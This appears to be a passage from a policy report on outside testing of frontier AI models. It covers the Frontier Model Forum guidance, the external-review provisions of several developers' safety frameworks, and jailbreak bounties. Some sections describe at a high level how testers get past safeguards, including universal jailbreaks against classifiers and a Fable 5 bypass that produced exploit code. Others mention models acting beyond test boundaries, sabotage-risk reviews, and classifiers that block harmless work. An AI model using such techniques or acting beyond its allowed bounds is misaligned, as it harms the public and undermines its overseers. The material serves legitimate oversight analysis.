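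In the report, the Forum is more candid about what such tests find than one might expect from a trade body. It reports that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities accessible. Safeguards that block a direct request may fail against an indirect one. The Forum also concedes that manual testing is slow, that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks might be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying to find them.

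The Forum suggests that how much of each kind of assessment a model gets should depend partly on how close it is to a threshold. It thinks targeted confirmation may be sufficient for a model far below one, while a model near or above a threshold "might benefit" from robustness work as well. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce experts, but it relies on the developer's own measurement of how close the model is. Suppose poor prompting had held the model in the example to 10 successes out of 50. The model would look safely below the threshold, and the guidance would favour targeted confirmation, even though an assessor using different methods would have the best chance of exposing the error. A methodology review might still catch it if the reviewer looked at how the developer had prompted the model.

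### Supplementation

In supplementation, outsiders help the developer do its own testing. Most often, they contribute specialist knowledge. A biosecurity expert might point out risks in a biological application that AI researchers would overlook, and an experienced hacker might judge whether a model's skills would be useful in a real attack. Outsiders may also bring methods from other fields, such as the safety analysis that high-risk industries use. In the example, an outside researcher could help write the 50 tasks.

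For supplementation, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a well-defined scope of work, clear lines of communication with the internal team, and a way for the experts to learn about the system without breaching confidentiality. It does not specify a model version or a set of documents. It lists weaknesses for the other kinds of work, but for supplementation it says only that success depends on good integration with the internal team and on the experts' standing in their field.

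The largest weakness is that no outsider has to judge the result. The Forum describes supplementation as "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model". A company can truthfully announce that third parties contributed to its assessment when they only wrote questions for it, and readers could not tell unless the company said which function the third parties served.

### What the wording leaves to the developer

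The report prescribes no standards. It covers approaches "used or considered" by various Frontier Model Forum members, so it could include a practice that no company has adopted, and it seldom identifies which company does what. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists more ambitious aims for the programme that produced the report, including "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements".

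The Forum's recommendations on access are firmer for documents than for models. A methodology review "requires" documentation of the test designs, and effective holistic reviews "require" a comprehensive set of documents. Replication is impossible without a model, but the Forum says only that it "may involve" a near-identical version. In its general principles, the Forum says that effective assessments require documents, test results and "sometimes controlled model interaction", though it adds that robustness work typically requires more extensive hands-on use. A developer that preferred to share documents but not its model could find ample support for that in the guidance.

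Under the same principle, developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect sensitive property such as training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Security specialists commonly apply such rules. But the Forum doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and in practice the developer holds the information. Assessors often can't tell what they need until they have seen some of it. In the example, an assessor who received the scores but not the transcripts of the model's attempts would have no reason to suspect the scoring script.

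The Forum writes that a version of a model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" for an open-ended assessment. The two hedges are hard to justify for tests of dangerous abilities, where a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. In its April 2025 report on internal tests, the Forum treats distinguishing the two as part of accurate measurement, and outside assessors usually have fewer ways to do so. The Forum has good reason to be cautious, because a stolen model with few safeguards would be dangerous, and it asks assessors who receive one to give sufficient security guarantees. That risk is a reason to attach conditions to access, but the Forum's wording also leaves open whether the access is useful at all.

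The report also allows a developer's own staff to take part in third-party assessment. An open-ended assessment, according to the Frontier Model Forum, "can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the capability tests and build the safeguards. These assessors must have significant expertise in the relevant risks, but the Forum sets no test of sufficient independence, such as a separate reporting line to the board. They may have months with a model where an outsider has days, and a company can show them things it would show nobody else. But their pay and careers depend on the company whose claims they are checking. Their work is not external testing in the usual sense, yet a developer could cite the Forum's report on third-party assessment to justify relying on it.

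The report sets no minimum testing time, which matters a great deal to evaluators. The Forum says that holistic reviews work best with "sufficient time for thorough analysis", and that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Neither phrase is specific enough to help an evaluator who wants more time than the developer has given them.

The report gives assessors no right to publish either. The Forum asks for comprehensive reporting of results and openness about their limitations, but does not say that anyone outside the company should receive them. It expects assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and leaves rules for sharing findings to future work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control,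 no significant other business with the companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. The Frontier Model Forum's report includes none of these conditions. It calls for "independence of judgment" but has no rule on who pays the assessor or how to handle a conflict of interest.

Such loose guidance is defensible. In August 2025 few organisations could do this work securely and well, their methods differed, and no technical standards existed for testing frontier models. A fixed rule on access or time might have locked in poor methods or gone unmet for lack of assessors. The report's list of what each kind of assessment cannot detect is also useful to anyone commissioning one. But the shortage of assessors explains the lack of standards on method much better than the lack of guidance on publication. Letting an evaluator publish a summary, after the company has checked it for dangerous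 details, does not require mature science or more experts.

### What followed by December 2026

The Forum acknowledged in the report that other industries already have standards for third-party testing, with established terms such as verification, validation and accreditation. It did not match its three functions to them, but said it planned "a follow-on publication" to do so. That would help a board or a regulator judge how close a "confirmatory assessment" of an AI model comes to what another industry would accept as independent verification.

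The Frontier Model Forum came closest to formal standards a month later, when it commented on the planned US testing standard. It singled out the third-party report and summarised its three functions, but did not map them to existing terms.

The next report in the series, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), came out in February 2026 and focused on cyber risk. Later briefs covered subjects including incident reporting, the security of AI agents and evaluations in several languages. In late August 2026, the online version of the third-party report still included the promise of the mapping. The Forum's list of publications in September included neither the mapping nor a revised edition of the report, and there is no sign that either appeared in the following three months.

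In November the Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores methods of getting past a model's safeguards from zero to three on four criteria: how much the method adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the added capability counts most. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime. According to the 2025 report, assessors' results were hard to compare, and a common scale would help with that for attacks on cyber safeguards. It would not change which model the testers receive, how long they have to test it or whether they can publish.

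## The role of outside evaluators in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum describes what outside assessors can do, but any commitment about when a company will use them appears in that company's own safety framework. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all give outsiders a role, but none gives them the power to stop a release. Anthropic goes furthest, with rules on who may review its evidence, what the reviewer sees and what the reviewer may publish. OpenAI promises outside tests when it thinks a release warrants them, and Google DeepMind promises little beyond involving outsiders where it sees fit.

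Anthropic's current framework, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The latest known edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, but it is unclear whether a new edition was in force by December.

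| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers outside involvement? | A report that is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model; a request from Anthropic's trust; roughly once a year for compliance | OpenAI's view that a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" | "Where required or appropriate" |
| What do outsiders do? | Review evidence; audit compliance with procedures; test models "as appropriate" | Test the model; attack its safeguards; give opinions on the evidence | "Help inform and guide the approach" |
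| Who chooses them? | Anthropic, with the trust's approval for reviewers of evidence | OpenAI | Not specified |
| Who receives the findings? | The public, minus confidential details, though a review the trust requests may be private; not specified for compliance | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for expert opinions; not specified for tests | Not specified |
| Can a finding delay a release? | Only if Anthropic's leaders act on it | Only if OpenAI's leaders act on it | Only if Google acts on it |

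### Anthropic's external reviews

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outsiders several roles in the Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers the dangers Anthropic's models pose, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. It includes test results from external parties "as appropriate", and the staff who draft it will "usually" seek comments from trusted outside experts. The most demanding provision is external review, in which an outside organisation reads a nearly unredacted version of the report and publishes a commentary on it.

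The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks and whether its reasoning holds. The reviewer then explains any disagreement with the main claims and recommends ways to reduce the risk. The review also assesses the redactions in the public version, including whether any bear on the disagreements, so that readers can learn whether the reviewer thinks the redacted passages matter.

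Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and their managers must not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and managers also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on work for companies like itself, but the policy doesn't specify who pays for a review. Evaluators have their own rules on payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, refuses payment for other work, discloses which arrangement applies, and never accepts funding that depends on its results.

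Anthropic picks the reviewer after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, can also request a review of any Risk Report, in public or in private. It had not used this power when the August 2026 report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment risk assessment, but this is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

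The review normally comes too late to affect the decision it examines. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then send the report to the board and the Trust, and the outside reviewer receives it within a week. If the board received a report on 1 March, the reviewer might get it on 8 March, and Anthropic would ask for the reviewer's public comments by 7 April. The models on sale at the report's cut-off date would have been available to customers throughout. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, and may require this later.

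Anthropic can also release a new model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis at release, but the rules on external review don't apply to that analysis. Anthropic's most capable model could therefore be on the market for months before an external reviewer sees a full report on it.

### When Anthropic must arrange a review

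Anthropic calls external review an experiment and a practice it is working towards. The company has to complete a review only if the Trust asks for one or a Risk Report meets two conditions. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The second is that the report is "significantly redacted", so that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition.

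These conditions leave out biology, where outside expertise is especially useful. The policy has a separate threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. A heavily redacted report on such a model would not need an outside reviewer unless the model had also crossed the research threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, its assessment of chemical and biological risk relied largely on subjective evidence, and the company disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public part. Anthropic argues that automated AI research could make every other danger develop faster, which is a good reason to review the research evidence, but that doesn't make redacted claims about weapons easier for the public to check.

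The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Alternatively, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal pace, or two years of progress in one; it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling; and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, so double the pace would produce an 81-fold gain.

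Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. The threshold is no longer met if, for example, AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it, because overall progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI keeps speeding up the development of still better AI, and that steady progress doesn't show this. The reasoning is fair, but the same definition determines when an outsider must see the evidence, so the revision also removed the duty to arrange a review in such cases.

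### What METR and SecureBio reviewed

Anthropic tried external review before its policy included a rule on it. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action a model takes on its own. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic wrote on its alignment blog that it wanted to practise the review process before a safety decision depended on such a report.

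In the next review, METR (2026) assessed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February 2026, then a revised version that Anthropic supplied on 3 March. METR published both assessments and explained how they differed.

METR was harsher about the first Risk Report under the new policy, also from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, even in an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic expected to make. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary from October 2026, describes METR as questioning the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting while affirming that the risk was low. METR (2026) announced its findings on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale.

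SecureBio has also carried out a pilot review of an Anthropic Risk Report. Its report on the review describes how an assessor could draw public conclusions about the risk if they had all the non-public data behind a decision and answers to follow-up questions.

METR's review of the August 2026 report is the clearest example of what readers of the public version can miss. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration in its progress at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.2. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident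 of that difference.

METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Since Anthropic had not concluded that any model was highly capable, the two-part rule did not require it to have the report reviewed. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish an uncomfortable number.

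METR still could not publish everything, because the policy lets reviewers criticise Anthropic freely but requires them to protect confidential information, including intellectual property and the cost or size of a model. METR's separate study of research speed at Anthropic came out at the same time with extensive redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

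### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the research threshold. According to Zinner, an amended prospectus bases this claim on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second concerns a single model.

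They do make it unclear whether the next Risk Report needs an outside reviewer. The company's progress can meet the threshold, but the rule on mandatory review applies to a report that covers a model that has crossed it. Anthropic could say that it has no such model yet. A summary table in the policy suggests that review is needed anyway, since it lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" among the company's plans once the threshold is met and doesn't mention redaction. However, a footnote says the table adds nothing to the commitments elsewhere. Anthropic could therefore adopt the narrower reading, though this would be awkward because it has just told investors that it has met the threshold.

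A review would be particularly useful here because the determination depends on forecasts. Zinner notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't communicate because of Anthropic's redactions, and that the filing omits which models these are and how much acceleration Anthropic expects. Under the policy's schedule, the next report is due by February 2027.

### Anthropic's compliance audit

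Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review, on "approximately an annual basis", of whether it followed its own policy. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promises an outside audit of compliance with its safety framework. Anthropic's review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor would check that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people, but would not assess its conclusions.

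Such a check can still find lapses. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in reviewing its own first year under the policy, it found that one set of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The late tests were harmless. The missing techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was, although Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

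The policy gives the Trust no role in approving the compliance auditor, and its detailed conflict-of-interest rules apply only to reviewers of Risk Reports. It also does not require Anthropic to publish the audit results, so the company could withhold a critical audit every year.

### OpenAI's tests on request

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model independently if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing of a capability. It will also arrange for outsiders to attack the model's safeguards, particularly for models above its "High" capability threshold, if it decides that the safeguards warrant this testing and good testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises on releases, may also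 ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

Of these, only the expert opinion has a stated role in the release decision. The committee considers it along with other material before making a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. An outside test might well influence the committee too, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the result or to publish it separately from its own results.

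OpenAI could comply with its framework without using an outside evaluator, by concluding that no release warranted one. The framework also sets no minimum testing time, so OpenAI did not violate it by giving SecureBio less time with Astra than agreed, though it did break that agreement.

OpenAI has used outsiders in ways that fit its framework. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses to see whether it could reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Because this took a lot of computing power, OpenAI invited third parties to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Over several weeks it shared records of the model's attempts and collected recommendations for improving the tests, which came early enough to change them.

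Outside testing can also cause incidents. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had seen models act beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests use models with lowered safeguards, so a developer has good reason to check a tester's security first. OpenAI's condition that outside evaluation be "feasible" allows such a check, but it also allows OpenAI to turn testers away because a launch is close.

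In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

### Google DeepMind's general promise

Google DeepMind lists four core components of a safety framework. Three are about its own work: identifying dangerous capability levels, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing safeguards. The fourth is to involve external parties "where required or appropriate" so that they can "help inform and guide the approach". Google DeepMind repeats this fourth component on the web page for the current version.

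"Required" presumably refers to laws and contracts, which would bind Google anyway. In all other cases, Google decides what is "appropriate". The framework also leaves the outsider's role open, so an academic who commented on a draft of it would count as having informed the approach, even without testing a model or seeing any results.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April 2026 version, judges the framework an improvement overall, partly because it raises the security standard for misuse risks. It also calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The higher standard makes models harder to steal, but the framework does not require anyone outside the company to confirm Google's view of how dangerous they are.

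### How the outsider's role changed

The early frameworks mostly described outside oversight as something to work out later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that all expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by third parties or boards. The companies' approaches then diverged.

The role of outside evaluators grew slightly at Google DeepMind. In the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. By September 2025, version 3.0 listed the involvement of external parties among the core components, in the same words as today. This is a slightly firmer commitment than a plan to explore the idea.

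OpenAI reduced the role of outside evaluators in its framework. In the beta version of December 2023, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluation results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often, and OpenAI's leadership or board could also request an audit. Version 2, the current one, replaced this commitment with third-party tests that OpenAI arranges if it thinks they are warranted. It also added useful tests in which outsiders attack the safeguards, but it leaves open whether any outsider will be involved.

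Anthropic gave outsiders a larger role in its policy while weakening the policy itself. The October 2024 version added outside expert input to the company's assessments and already included the yearly compliance review. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, introduced Risk Reports and external reviews of them. Two months later, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers.

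The same rewrite dropped the pledge that had given outsiders' findings most of their potential to constrain Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. If an outside team had shown in 2025 that the filters against biological weapons were easy to defeat, and Anthropic had accepted the finding, it would have had to fix the filters or hold the model back. Under version 3.4, it could proceed after reporting the weakness candidly and explaining why the benefits justified the risk.

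Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has to catch up. It says it remains free to pause at any other time. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes the loss of the unilateral commitment.

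Anthropic's old pledge to stop was somewhat weaker than it sounded, since the company itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate. But outsiders could still compare their findings with that pledge. Reviewers today can publish better-informed criticism than anyone could in 2023, but its effect depends on whether employees, customers, investors or legislators respond.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation with requirements for testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would supply some of what the policy lacks (Amodei, 2026). He says Anthropic hopes to formalise the first steps it has taken voluntarily. One of those steps was giving METR employee-level access that autumn. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect before that access began and does not provide for it, so Anthropic could end the access without changing the policy.

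## Red-teaming networks and jailbreak bounties run by developers

Developers can use red-teaming networks or jailbreak bounties to have outsiders attack their models without hiring an evaluation organisation. A red-teaming network is a list of paid experts the company can call on, while a jailbreak bounty rewards people who get past a model's safeguards under set rules. Bounties also help companies keep the 2023 pledge to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. In both cases, the company chooses the target and usually decides what the public learns.

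### OpenAI's network of paid experts

OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network in 2023 and closed them on 1 December that year. It wanted specialists in fields as varied as chemistry, child safety and law, with no conflicts of interest. It did not require experience with AI.

OpenAI calls on network members whose expertise suits a project, which may concern an unreleased model or one already on sale. It agrees the hours with each member, which may be as few as five to ten a year, and pays for time spent on a project. Members work under a non-disclosure agreement and may have to keep a project confidential indefinitely, though they can still publish their other research. OpenAI says it has published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts.

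A standing network lets a company find a toxicologist quickly and bring back people who know its earlier models. But a tester with five hours can do little more than try a few lines of attack and judge the answers. OpenAI also chooses which findings to publish, so readers of a system card can't tell how many it left out. OpenAI described the network as a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits".

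### How a standing bounty works

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out unusually detailed rules. Applicants fill in a form, and Anthropic sends those it accepts an invitation through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, with the same safeguards that customers encounter. Anthropic also gives them a set of harmful biological questions that the model should refuse to answer.

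The tester then looks for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets forbidden answers to a wide range of questions. This tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic grades each submission by how detailed and accurate the answers are. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to its "sole criteria and discretion".

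Afterwards, the tester may tell people that the programme exists and that they took part. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or reveal the questions or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever the tester submits.

OpenAI's biology bounties follow a similar pattern. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. It offered the same prizes for GPT-5 that September. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept the top prize but cut the number of questions to five. All three rounds put the prompts, the model's answers and the findings under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme, extended it to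 GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

The number of questions in a contest affects how strong a safeguard looks. Suppose a jailbreak technique has an independent 80% chance of getting a usable answer to each question. In a single pass, it would succeed on every question about 11% of the time in a ten-question contest and about 33% of the time in a five-question contest. Retries would narrow this gap, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is still weaker evidence of a strong safeguard when the contest required more answers.

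When OpenAI raised the prize, it did not report how many people had entered earlier rounds or whether anyone had won. It might have raised the prize to attract more testers, or because nobody had won the smaller one. These explanations have very different implications for the safeguards.

Google's AI bounty mostly covers problems other than jailbreaks. In 2023, Google extended its rewards for abuse reports to generative AI. It received more than 140 reports in the first year and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Google had paid more than $430,000 by the time it launched a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program, about two years after the extension. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks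 and alignment problems, although Google encourages people to report them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum reward at $30,000.

Someone could therefore earn a reward for finding a security hole in a Gemini product, but not for getting Gemini to explain how to grow a pathogen. The $430,000 is evidence that Google pays for useful security reports, but it is almost no evidence of how well Gemini resists misuse in biology. It is unclear whether Meta, Microsoft or xAI ran a comparable jailbreak bounty in 2026.

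### What the bounties found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the fullest public results for any of these contests. The table combines its figures with those SecurityWeek reported for a bounty Anthropic held before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Anthropic bounty | Participants | Effort | Prizes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, results published February 2025 | 183 active | More than 3,000 hours over two months | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
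| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions | $55,000 paid | Four cleared all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Before the release of Fable 5, 2026 | Not stated | More than 1,000 hours | Not stated | No universal jailbreak |

In the first contest, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. The prototype classifiers withstood the attempts, but they also blocked too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run. A filter that blocks enough legitimate work can be very hard to beat, so the result was less impressive than the hours participants spent would suggest. Anthropic later reported an improved version that avoided most of these problems.

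The public demonstration lasted a week and used eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. It had promised $10,000 and $20,000 to the first entrants to clear the contest in different ways, but paid all four.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate users who repeatedly set them off.

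Anthropic's definition of success made the result look better for the company. Two of the four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic did not count their techniques as universal or borderline. Someone who wanted those answers would still have obtained them. To its credit, Anthropic published these results along with the one that met its definition.

The Fable 5 result is harder to interpret because the published figures include only the hours and the outcome. If every hour of testing had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, 1,000 hours without one would rule out only rates above about three per 1,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of testing in the public demonstration would produce about 11 universal jailbreaks. The real uncertainty is probably greater because testers' skills vary widely. Users of a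 popular model can also spend more than 1,000 hours on it within minutes of its release.

### Three hard cases for the definition

A paid contractor under a non-disclosure agreement still counts as an external tester and may find the same flaws as an independent evaluator. But if the company ignores a serious finding, the contractor can't warn anyone, so the public gets little more protection than it would from an employee's report. Developers that cite "external red teaming" in a system card should therefore disclose whether the testers could publish their findings.

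A public contest on a released model is external testing but not pre-deployment testing. The February 2025 demonstration was pre-deployment testing only for the classifiers, which were not yet in production, because the model behind them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already on sale. Anthropic later held a similar bounty on an updated version of the classifiers, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offering up to $25,000. If a company puts the same classifiers on its next model, it can truthfully claim that outsiders tested its safeguards before release, even though no outsider has tested the new model. The safeguards might perform differently on that model, for example because it can understand disguised requests that the old one could not.

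A bounty on one safeguard reveals little about a model's underlying abilities, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would pass as easily as a capable model with a good filter. In a separate set of automated tests, Anthropic tried 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, although the model had the same knowledge of chemistry in both cases.

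Even a successful jailbreak is limited evidence of a model's ability. In the public demonstration, the grader compared a participant's answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and looked for shared details. This is a sensible way to measure how much gets past a filter, but if the unfiltered answer contained a mistake that would ruin the recipe, a participant who extracted the same mistake could still pass. An expert in the subject would have to examine the answers to determine whether they would help someone make a weapon.

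### Advantages and limits

Bounties are good at bringing many people to a narrow problem. Few evaluation organisations could produce 300,000 chat interactions in a week. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing, and most participants received nothing. Jailbreaking attracts people who enjoy it, and I would not expect a company to get that much skilled labour so cheaply for a test that nobody found interesting.

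The participants also resemble real attackers, since they work through prompts and have no inside knowledge of the filter. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* argues that people who enjoy finding flaws think differently from those who build the defences. HackerOne sells access to such people, but the claim is plausible, and the demonstration did expose weaknesses that Anthropic could work on. The private biology programmes are less realistic because they admit only applicants the company has vetted, but that is a reasonable trade-off for keeping dangerous answers away from strangers.

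Developers can also run bounties on safeguards they have not yet deployed. Anthropic did this in one programme, which let it fix problems in a safety system before customers depended on it.

The main objection is that the developer chooses what counts as a problem. Anthropic's standing bounty covers universal jailbreaks in biology, so it excludes evidence that the model deceives its users, as well as a method that produces only one dangerous answer. Anthropic has good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because they give an attacker help with every step of a project, and rewarding every bad answer would overwhelm its reviewers. The objection becomes serious when a company cites a narrow bounty as evidence that a model is safe in general.

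### Findings from uninvited researchers

The most consequential jailbreak report of 2026 came from outside the bounty programs. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

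Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, also thought the government had overreacted. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

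Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The earlier claim that the bounty had found no universal jailbreak could still be true, because the Amazon technique was narrow. But the episode shows that officials could learn little from that claim about the jailbreaks they might have to deal with.

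A lone researcher has less influence than Amazon, a large company that works closely with Anthropic. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5 and rejected it. Anthropic said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a complaint about its own product.

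Uninvited researchers also take a legal risk. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and a good-faith test can look like misuse in a company's logs. Researchers may lose accounts they need for their work or fear a lawsuit. Bounty participants have permission, but only within the programme's rules. Anthropic, for example, lets participants use their free access only for authorised red teaming.

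### Proposals for a safe harbour and shared flaw reports

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would also protect their accounts from suspension. To help distinguish researchers from attackers, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

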